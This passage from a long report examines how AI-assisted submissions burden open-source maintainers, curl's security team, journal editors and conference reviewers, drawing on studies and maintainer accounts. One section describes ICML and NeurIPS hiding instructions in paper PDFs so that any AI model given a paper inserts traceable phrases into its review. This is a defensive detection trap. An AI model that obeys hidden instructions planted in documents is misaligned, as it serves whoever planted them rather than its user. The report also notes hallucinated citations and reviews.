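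Most of the flagged changes were small. The median one added or deleted 37 lines in two files, and maintainers closed half of the unmerged ones within about six hours. They merged only 11 of the flagged changes, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a merge rate of about 85% in an older study of 291 projects that predates AI coding tools. The comparison is of limited use because maintainers mostly apply the label to changes they have decided to reject.

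Contributors disclosed their use of AI in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% they admitted it after a maintainer asked. The disclosure rate is a poor guide to AI-assisted contributions in general, because a contributor who tests a change and openly says AI helped is less likely to get the label, at least in projects that permit AI.

The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each pull request. The table shows the most common reasons and two less common ones related to testing. A pull request could have several reasons.

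| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| No visible benefit to the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Contributor's profile, such as a new account sending many changes | 82 | 68 |
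| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |
| Fixed a fault that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed | 46 | 35 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Maintainers cited a failed build, which a machine can detect, in only 42 cases. As with invalid bug reports, many of the other faults are visible only to someone who knows the project. A passing build can also be misleading. In one case the contributor had removed the configuration of the automatic checks, apparently to make the build pass.

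The paper states that most of the pull requests got no reason, but the count for that group is only 439, a quarter of the 1,779 that the researchers could still read. The real number may be higher because some cases must be missing from the counts. All the counts, including those for bots, add up to slightly less than 1,779, even though some pull requests had several reasons.

Counts of flagged cases can't measure how much work AI-written contributions cause. Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound, because the data omit projects that close slop without using the word. Some of the growth may reflect more maintainers learning the term. The data record how soon maintainers closed a pull request, but not how long they worked on it. The contributions that take the most work may be plausible ones, which maintainers review in full and then merge or reject without calling them slop.

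Afroz and colleagues, in a study that Raskin and colleagues summarize, avoid the problem with the label by looking at all pull requests in 294 projects. In 2025 the number of pull requests rose, the share that maintainers merged fell, and one-time contributors did worse relative to others than before. This supports the idea that maintainers now reject more, though the study doesn't measure their time either. Better figures will be hard to get because every open-source project governs itself, according to a report by a group from the Association for Computing Machinery, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

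The study also can't show how often maintainers flag the wrong pull requests. The researchers removed 173 false matches from the search results, such as those where "slop" meant something unrelated, but accepted the maintainer's verdict on the rest. Measuring the error rate would require reviewers to judge a mix of flagged and unflagged pull requests without knowing which had been flagged.

Only 4.1% of contributors protested the label, which Raskin and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But a beginner whose own clumsy code is labeled AI-generated may leave without protesting, so the true error rate could be much higher. The 117 cases labeled only because they looked AI-generated are the most doubtful, since such impressions are unreliable.

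### Two maintainers, two experiences

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion and two related projects for storing and processing data. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) writes that the number and size of pull requests became overwhelming over the past year. Many come from new contributors, with long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it solves. The maintainers introduced limits after some people sent more than ten in a day. When Lamb comments on a change, the reply often comes within minutes and looks like an unedited AI answer. Lamb could use an AI tool directly and sees no value in doing so through another person.

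Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the projects needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment. Now established contributors often wait weeks for a review, and larger projects make less progress, though Lamb also blames a personal habit of starting too many things at once. From now on Lamb plans to give priority to four groups:

1. People who actually use the software.
2. People who have contributed before.
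3. People whose changes other contributors have already approved.
4. People with established GitHub accounts.

This ranking shifts the wait for review from regular contributors to newcomers, including careful ones, without adding reviewing time. Lamb concedes that newcomers will find it harder to build a record.

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding a terminal (a text window for typing commands) to an app, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) reports that early AI-written fixes in other people's copies of the code patched symptoms and were not worth merging, but that over the last year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Users who once sent only a bug report now send a detailed patch with it, and de Icaza is grateful because each patch points to a problem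 somebody actually had.

The patches still need work. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before reading it line by line, and pays for this personally. These reviews find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. If a contributor disappears after sending an important fix, de Icaza finishes it. De Icaza also sends AI-assisted code to other projects and objects to rules based on how somebody wrote a change. The Godot game engine project rejected one of de Icaza's fixes under its AI rules after de Icaza disclosed using AI.

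There is a little evidence that AI-assisted code can work out well once it is in a project. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 151 projects whose developers acknowledged using AI and reported no general increase in code churn, a measure of how much code developers change. But the result provides little information about the changes that maintainers rejected or the effort of sorting them.

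Lamb and de Icaza published their accounts about a month apart, so improvements in AI models can't explain why they differ. They also agree on a lot. Lamb would happily review a user's AI-written patch, and de Icaza finds it infuriating when contributors paste review comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces.

The most likely explanation is that Lamb and de Icaza hear from different people. Lamb wants to put users first, while de Icaza assumes that nearly every contributor is a user. This may well be true of SwiftTerm, since someone who patches a terminal library has probably run into the bug in their own app. Famous projects also attract people who want credit or are trying out an agent. The higher slop estimates for large projects fit this explanation, as does the concentration of flagged cases in two popular libraries.

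De Icaza and Lamb also seem to compare AI-written patches with different alternatives. Suppose a fix takes three hours to write from scratch, while reviewing and repairing somebody's AI-written version takes one. De Icaza describes a maintainer who would otherwise have written the fix, and who would save two hours in this example. Lamb describes one who would otherwise have worked on a regular contributor's more important change, so the patch would take an hour away from that work.

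De Icaza's AI reviews probably help too, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI to vet contributions, yet reviews on large projects still take longer.

Neither maintainer gives the number of pull requests or the hours each one takes, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to volume. If volume matters most, SwiftTerm could run into Lamb's problem as it becomes more popular, even if the patches stay good. De Icaza acknowledges that this way of reviewing would be hard to scale in projects where a few core maintainers are already overloaded.

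## How correct reports overloaded the curl project

In 2026 the reports that curl's maintainers received got much better, but there were too many of them. SwiftTerm may yet have the same problem. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026) that libcurl has roughly thirty billion installations. It runs in phones, cars and medical devices.

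No company or foundation owns curl. Slides by Stenberg (2026) list seven people on its security team. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, with support from the software company wolfSSL, sponsors, donors and customers who buy support contracts. Some of the checking is therefore paid work, but most users pay nothing. Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001 but has never been a customer or a sponsor, according to Stenberg's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026).

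When a security report arrives, the team verifies the claim and judges its severity. If the flaw is real, the team also has to write a fix, work out when the bug entered the code, and publish an advisory, all while corresponding with the person who reported it. Stenberg lists these steps in *The pressure* (2026). The team has to complete all of them for a true report but can close a false one after the first step or two.

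### The false reports of 2025

Researchers used to report flaws through HackerOne, a website that manages such reports for software projects. From April 2019 they could earn a cash reward (a bug bounty) from an outside program. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg credits the rewards with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, at a cost of just over $100,000. More than 15% of submissions in those years turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%.

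Stenberg mainly blamed AI slop. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced an instant ban for anyone who submitted it and wrote that curl had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". By the following January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to an interview quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026). But the team had to find the good reports among many bad ones. Stenberg also suspected that researchers had already found the easy flaws, which would have lowered the confirmation rate even without AI.

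At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards to remove the incentive for made-up reports. But money can't fully explain those reports, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's numbers rose sharply.

The project also moved its reports to GitHub, which Stenberg (2026) called a mistake in *curl security moves again*. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, and the team had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Far fewer reports had arrived in February, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether people had lost interest without the money or hadn't found the new address.

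### More true reports, and more work

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem by late April. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, yet 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. When somebody asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Reports were also coming in at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards doesn't explain that increase, though it may have put off some careless senders.

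In May, curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The table gives a rough estimate based on these ratios, assuming exactly one report a day for spring 2026.

| Period | Reports per 100 days | Confirmation rate | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 22 | about 15% | about 3 | about 19 |
| 2025 | about 50 | below 5% | fewer than 3 | about 48 |
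| Spring 2026 | about 100 | about 15% | about 15 | about 85 |

On this estimate, the team had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle as in 2025. It also had to reject more reports as vulnerabilities, because the growth in volume outweighed the gain in quality. Many of those 85 rejected reports were still useful. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug. Such bugs need a fix even if they don't need an advisory. That leaves around 42 reports per 100 days with no new fault to repair, so false reports remained a large part of the load, even though they were no longer the invented ones of the year before.

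Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports and working longer hours than ever, after years of typically working 50-hour weeks. With half the release cycle still to go, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, already a record. By June 12 there were eighteen, according to his weekly email that day. The security work also left other contributors' pull requests unreviewed, and his email a week earlier mentioned an apology to them.

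The team could have ignored the reports, as Stenberg acknowledged, but its members felt responsible for software that runs on many devices. Some also sell curl support, which includes providing secure releases. Attackers can also use the same AI tools to find the same flaws.

### A month without vulnerability reports

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The HackerOne form closed on July 1 and reopened on August 3. People could still submit ordinary bug reports and pull requests through GitHub, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August.

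The maintainers used the time to review waiting pull requests, return to neglected code and fill gaps in the documentation, and some of them traveled. Stenberg recounts in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they all felt relieved within days. One formal difficulty was that curl assigns its own numbers in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and organizations that do so have to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the organization above curl in the CVE system could step in if needed, but no such case came up.

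The month-long pause also tested, unintentionally, whether companies would pay for access to the checkers. No new customers bought a support contract. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, but companies may not have heard about the pause, may have needed more than seven weeks to approve a contract, or may have expected somebody else to pay for fixes that everyone receives.

The first report arrived within half an hour of the form reopening, but the surge that the team had feared didn't follow. In his weekly email of August 8, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. His April 11 email gave the same numbers for an ordinary week. Some researchers had perhaps lost interest or turned to other projects. The pause didn't remove any flaws from the code, though, and it delayed the repair of those that researchers would have reported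 in July.

The next serious report shows the risk of such a delay. On September 15 Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported a flaw that the company's new OSS Scanner had helped find. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the server's code. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely and a crash more probable, but he still rated the severity HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four levels. No curl flaw had received that rating since 2023.

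The team confirmed Tong's report within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The new version came out on October 14 with fixes for this flaw and 21 less serious ones. If Tong had sent the same report on July 1, the team wouldn't have read it for a month.

The load didn't fall after the release. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work over more people but not to reduce the work per report. He concedes that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The team can't dismiss all the minor flaws, because the CVE system has an appeals process through which another organization would list them. But the team has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

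### Forty-five findings from Anthropic's scanner

Anthropic opened OSS Scanner to open-source projects on October 8. It searches their code for vulnerabilities for free and sends the results to the maintainers without a human checking them first. Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In *OSS Scanner*, Cornelißen (2026) observes that the service solves Anthropic's shortage of reviewers, while its value to maintainers depends on how much time they have.

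Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This probably didn't describe curl, since Stenberg had just called its key maintainers strained and overloaded. Max Dymond, one of them, enrolled the project anyway in late October. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws.

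On November 5 curl received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic had supplied the computing, and its models had written the reports, along with scripts to reproduce the failures and many proposed patches. Stenberg split the archive into separate public reports, partly by hand, and posted them over several days to soften the impact on the team. The maintainers then worked through the 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

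| Verdict | Findings | What the maintainers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of LOW severity | 5 | Fix it and publish an advisory |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | Fix it |
| Not a bug | 3 | Nothing further |
| Completely wrong | 1 | Nothing further |

The wrong finding described correct code as a flaw. If the maintainers had accepted the recommended patch without checking it, they would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

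Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, the team had yet to deal with eleven of the bugs and hadn't started on the separate list of 23. He doesn't say how many hours this took.

curl's 11% confirmation rate is far below the 94% in Anthropic's running count of its own findings. By November 2, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed (Anthropic, 2026). But the count includes real bugs that a maintainer might not fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. In curl's batch, 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, pointed to a real problem of some kind. Much of the difference between 11% and 94% may therefore come from how each side distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities, and curl had recently made its own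 definition stricter.

Even experts change their minds about whether a bug is a vulnerability. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug, according to his weekly email of April 18. Two earlier batches of findings from professionals also contained few confirmed vulnerabilities. An AI-assisted review by the security company Trail of Bits produced 22 issues, and the team had confirmed only one as a vulnerability by June 12. Of five findings from a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, one was a vulnerability, one was a bug and three described limitations that curl already documented, according to a post by Stenberg that Tsai quotes.

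### What the fixes are worth

By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, making curl's users safer. One fix by a handful of people can reach billions of devices, so even many hours of checking may be worthwhile for society. But the maintainers do most of this work, while most of the benefit goes to users who have never heard of curl.

Whether the fixes are worth the work depends on what they prevent. Nearly all of the recent flaws were of LOW or MEDIUM severity. Stenberg complains that AI models try combinations of options that no real application would use, then report the result as a vulnerability. Listing such a flaw in the CVE catalog also forces everyone who ships curl to respond. A large US power company once asked the curl team to update a copy of libcurl that a security scanner had flagged on its Windows computers. The team couldn't help, because another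 program had installed that copy and only that program's makers could safely replace it.

After the November batch, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But the same scanner had helped find the worst flaw in three years. A project that left the program would avoid dozens of minor findings but might miss the next serious one.

The security company Aisle has found more flaws in curl than anyone else, and its reports have been much more welcome. Its engineers also used AI, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year. But skilled people at Aisle backed up the findings, and its employees contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg describes the cooperation as entirely positive. Because Aisle did some of the checking and repair, the curl project benefited from the findings while spending less of its own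 time on them.

### The same reports elsewhere

The growth in valid reports extends well beyond curl. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, said they saw the same trend. The poll was informal and didn't measure the size of the increase, and people who had noticed a change were probably the most likely to answer.

The evidence is better for the Linux kernel. Its security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day in early 2026, according to a comment by the maintainer Willy Tarreau that Willison (2026) quotes. That is about a twentyfold increase, much steeper than curl's. Tarreau added that most of the reports were now correct and that the team had to bring in more maintainers.

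Linux also has a problem with duplicate reports. In May its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix already existed. A duplicate can be correct and still be of no use to the project. Torvalds asked researchers to understand what they had found and to send a patch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

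Stenberg's claim that slop is practically gone is best read as describing curl, since the unread reports sent to Little CMS show that slop has not disappeared from every project.

Anthropic's running count covers many more projects, but only flaws that its own models found. By May 22, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled in under six months, from 1,499 to 4,458, though patches always lag behind reports, and some of the newer reports had not gone through human review and may be wrong. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW,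 2026).

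## Journal editors and peer reviewers

Scientific journals also have to look at whatever strangers send them, but they spread the checking over far more people than the curl project can. A manuscript usually passes through these steps:

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of format, plagiarism and research integrity | Publisher's staff, with software | Publisher |
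| First reading, which may end in a desk rejection | Staff editor or academic editor | Publisher for staff editors, mostly universities for academic ones |
| Finding reviewers | The same editor | The same |
| Review | Usually two or three outside researchers | Their employers, or the reviewers themselves in their free time |
| Revision | Authors | Authors' employers and funders |
| Final editing and publication | Publisher's staff | Publisher, from subscriptions or authors' fees |

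Publishers differ in how much they rely on salaried and volunteer work. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) contrasts the American Physical Society, which employs professional editors alongside outside academics, with Sage, a commercial publisher that relies heavily on volunteer academic editors. Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, works with more than a million reviewers and about 180,000 editors, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It has 75 employees dedicated to research integrity, or one for about every 41,000 manuscripts it receives a year.

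As a baseline from before ChatGPT, *A billion-dollar donation*, by Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, estimates that researchers spent about 131 million hours on peer review in 2020. The estimate starts from 4.7 million published articles. It assumes that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send to reviewers, and that an accepted manuscript takes three reviews and a rejected one takes two. This gives 21.8 million reviews, at six hours each. The US share alone was worth an estimated $1.5 billion, at an average academic wage of $69.25 an hour.

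Nobody measured those hours. Surveys of reviewers gave typical self-reported times of 5 to 8.5 hours per review, which would put the total between 109 and 185 million hours. Journals rarely pay for this work, but Aczel and colleagues think that universities and research institutes probably do, through reviewers' salaries.

Under the same assumptions, editors reject 45 of every 100 submissions at the desk, reject 25 after review, and accept 30. Reviewers write 140 reviews for the 55 manuscripts that pass the desk. Each desk rejection spares reviewers at least two reviews, or about 12 hours of work, though an editor still has to do a first reading.

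### More submissions and more desk rejections

ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. Achim cites figures showing that Elsevier received over 4.2 million manuscripts in 2025, about a fifth more than the 3.5 million it received in 2024. *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026) reports that the publisher's submissions grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

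The 33% figure may be a poor guide to the whole of 2026. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports 17% growth a year earlier, apparently also for the first quarter. If so, submissions must have grown by only about 4% in the rest of 2025, since growth for the full year was 7%.

The number of submissions can also grow faster than the number of papers, because a paper sent to three journals counts as three submissions. When editors reject more papers, authors send more of them elsewhere, and total submissions rise even if nobody writes more papers.

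Editors are rejecting more submissions. Journals on ScholarOne issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Desk rejections grew by 72% over those three years, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. All decisions on submissions grew by 43%.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of who did the additional work. If journals in 2022 rejected 25 manuscripts after review for every 30 they accepted, as estimated for 2020, then about four fifths of the additional decisions by 2025 were desk rejections, which editors made without reviewers. The number of manuscripts that reached reviewers would then have risen by only about 16%.

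Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, treats desk rejections as a reasonable proxy for quality. But they may partly reflect reviewer availability, because an editor who can't find reviewers has a reason to reject papers that would once have gone out for review.

### Why editors struggle to find reviewers

Reviewers on ScholarOne accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarizes a report by ScholarOne's owner, Silverchair. An editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. At that rate, an editor who sent 4.5 invitations one after another would spend about 18 days per review waiting for them. Inviting several people at once shortens the wait, but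 more people receive invitations.

Reviewers still accepted about as many invitations as before, or somewhat more, because the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average person in it took on fewer reviews, perhaps by a quarter to a third. That last estimate is the least certain because the pool could include many people who rarely review.

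Silverchair attributes the low acceptance rate for review invitations partly to how editors search for reviewers. The methods editors use most have the lowest acceptance rates, and inviting reviewers they already have a relationship with works best. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia also accept more often than those in the US, the UK and Western Europe. Silverchair sells software to publishers, so it has an interest in problems that better tools could ease, but its report is measured and describes peer review as "under accumulating strain, but working".

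### What AI can and can't explain

Reviewers became harder to recruit long before AI could write a paper. Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Most of the years between 2018 and 2024 also came before ChatGPT's release, and with figures for only the first and last year, it's impossible to say whether the decline sped up afterward.

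AI is a better explanation for the recent jump in submissions. The timing fits, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted many more preprints after they apparently began writing with AI. But Dahl concedes that ScholarOne's data can't separate AI-assisted papers from ordinary growth in research.

Submissions grew faster at small journals, but the reason is unclear. Journals that received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 saw an 81% increase in early 2026, compared with 20% for those that received more than 1,500. Careless authors may be choosing journals with little ability to screen them out, or researchers in growing fields may be finding new places to publish. Some of the difference could also be regression to the mean. A journal that received unusually few submissions in a quarter of 2025 would fall into the smallest group, and would then seem to grow quickly by returning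 to normal.

Whatever caused the increase, small journals are poorly equipped to handle it. An 81% increase may mean only ten more manuscripts a quarter, but Dahl notes that these journals tend to have part-time editors, volunteer boards and little administrative help.

AI has also made the first reading harder. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes articles that sound better because of AI even though "the underlying argument isn't quite there". An editor has to follow the argument to notice the problem, which takes longer than noticing bad prose.

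AI probably caused much of the recent acceleration in submissions, but little of the long decline in reviewers' willingness to accept invitations.

### Conferences that enlist their authors

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where thousands of papers arrive by the same deadline. AAAI-26, an AI conference held in January 2026, received nearly 29,000 papers for its main track. The organizers removed those that broke the submission rules, which left about 23,000, nearly twice as many as the year before.

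AAAI (2026) reports that the organizers expanded the program committee, whose members review the papers, to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times its previous size. The committee grew faster than the number of papers, so if its members shared the work equally, each had about a third less than the year before.

Many of the new reviewers were presumably authors. Because of the conference's size, AAAI expected everyone who submitted a paper to join the reviewer pool unless they had extenuating circumstances, and then selected reviewers by research experience. Together with the rejected submissions, the 23,000 papers had more than 75,000 authors.

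This returns some of the checking to the people who create the need for it, and shows that checking capacity can grow quickly when a field can require its members to help. But the added hours of review may be less useful than the existing ones, because at least three in five members of the enlarged committee can't have served on it the year before, although some had surely reviewed elsewhere.

The growth in AAAI submissions is weak evidence about the effect of AI writing tools, because the conference is about AI, and researchers and students have been moving into the field. About 20,000 of the submissions came from China.

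ICML, a large machine learning conference, also requires authors to help with peer review. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, authors must nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must serve in some role. But it is easier for a conference to make people submit reviews than to make them read the papers.

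### Reviewers who pass the work to AI

According to Silverchair, 53% of reviewers use AI for peer review tasks, mostly without guidance from the publisher. The figure covers both reviewers who read and check the paper themselves, then ask a chatbot to improve their English, and reviewers who upload the paper and submit the chatbot's answer, which leaves the checking to somebody else.

Suppose a reviewer uses an AI model to write a review that asks for two more experiments and claims that a proof has a gap. The editor can't tell from the text whether an expert found the gap or the model hallucinated it. The authors have to search for it, and if it doesn't exist, they have to write a rebuttal without knowing whether anyone has thought about the objection. The editor then has to decide who is right. The reviewer may have saved five hours, but the authors and the editor together may spend more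 than that.

ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also requires them to disclose their use of AI. But assigning responsibility to reviewers doesn't change who does the work of verification unless somebody detects the careless reviews.

In 2026, ICML gave reviewers a choice between two policies. One banned AI models altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

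The organizers then hid instructions in the PDF of every submission for an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to an AI model. A person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

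Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers under the ban used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at ICML. Of them, 398 were serving as reciprocal reviewers, as required for their own submissions, and ICML rejected all 497 of those submissions, about 2% of the total. It also deleted the reviews that violated the ban and removed from the pool the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

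The true rate of violations was surely higher than 1%, because that share is of all reviews, including those by people whom ICML allowed to use AI. The method also misses anyone who rewrites the AI's answer, and it was publicly known for most of the review period. But the organizers estimated only a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review.

Agarwal and colleagues show that hundreds of reviewers broke a rule they had agreed to, but make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews.

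Enforcement also took up other people's time. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so that work was wasted. The organizers apologized for the disruption. They warned area chairs, who supervise reviewers, that they might need to find replacements and that reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop answering. The rejections also affected co-authors, even those who had reviewed nothing.

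The traps can also mislead careful reviewers. NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper after noticing the hidden text because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate the review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. Auer argues that reviewers shouldn't be treated as suspects. But Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

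### AI reviews that carry a label

AAAI-26 openly used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write one review for each of the 22,977 papers under review, alongside at least two human reviews. The system produced all its reviews in less than a day. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey in which about half of the responding committee members and chairs agreed that the AI had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. About one in seven said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while more than half said it hadn't. Respondents also thought the AI tended to overemphasize minor issues.

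These AI reviews were labeled and added to the human ones, so authors and chairs knew how much to trust them. Authors and chairs still had one more review to read per paper, so the pilot is better evidence that AI can improve reviewing than that it saves anyone time.

Verma is skeptical of relying on AI judgments. In Verma's study, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than 25% of its submissions.

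That comparison may be unfair to the better models. The 137 papers may not be typical of the submissions, and if the conference accepted most of them, a rate of two thirds could be about right. Nobody told the models how selective to be, either, and all six are now well behind the best models available. But the study shows why an editor shouldn't accept an AI model's verdict merely because the review reads well.

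### A paper refused for lack of reviewers

In December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner published a journal's letter rejecting a survey of software practices in bioinformatics. The journal didn't criticize the manuscript. It wrote that submissions had risen dramatically in recent months and that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace", so it couldn't consider the paper. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) doesn't name the journal. The letter doesn't mention AI, but Turner links the rise in submissions to serious-looking articles becoming easier to write.

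Turner had also reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months. At six hours each, that is 78 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. Over the same period, Turner declined more review requests than ever before.

A journal that refuses papers in this way saves its reviewers work but creates more for authors. Turner and his colleagues have to submit the paper again, and another editor has to read it from the beginning. This is a single case, though, and delay doesn't yet seem to be most authors' main complaint. When Silverchair asked authors about problems with publishing, 60% named having to use several logins and only 19% named the wait for a decision, according to NISO.

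The same delay can do more harm to a researcher on a two-year contract than to a professor with a permanent post. Early-career researchers may also have extra reviewing to do, since Verma writes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Verma gives no figures for their share, so it's hard to say how much of the extra work they have taken on.

When papers are checked less thoroughly or not at all, the burden falls on readers. Turner's paper has been online as a preprint since July, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to judge it without a journal's help. Reviewers who are short of time may also let errors through. Dahl gives the example of a reference that an author's AI tool made up and that a reviewer, also relying on AI, fails to notice. In its *Form 20-F 2025*, RELX, which owns Elsevier, warns investors that it may not detect some erroneous or fraudulent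 papers.

Publishers gain less from growth than the rise in submissions suggests. RELX's *2025 results presentation* attributes growth in its primary research business to volume. Revenue in the division that includes Elsevier rose by about 3% in 2025, to £2.7 billion, while submissions rose by about 20%. The division also sells databases and other tools, so the comparison is rough. Publishers earn money mainly from what they publish, and handling a rejected manuscript takes staff time.

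Aczel and colleagues point out that because publishers pay almost nothing for reviewers' time, efforts to lower the price of publishing may not reduce the cost of reviewing.

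## Invented citations in papers and court filings

A made-up reference should be much easier to catch than a weak argument, because anyone with an internet connection can usually find out whether the cited work exists. But few people treat checking as their job. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 94 researchers in which 41.5% of authors admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

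GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting invented citations, first drew wide attention to such citations in papers submitted to leading AI conferences. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, it reported that 50 of the 300 submissions it scanned each contained at least one. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, describes the company's next scan, which found invented citations in at least 53 accepted papers, each of which had been read by three or more reviewers.

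### Three ways a citation can fail

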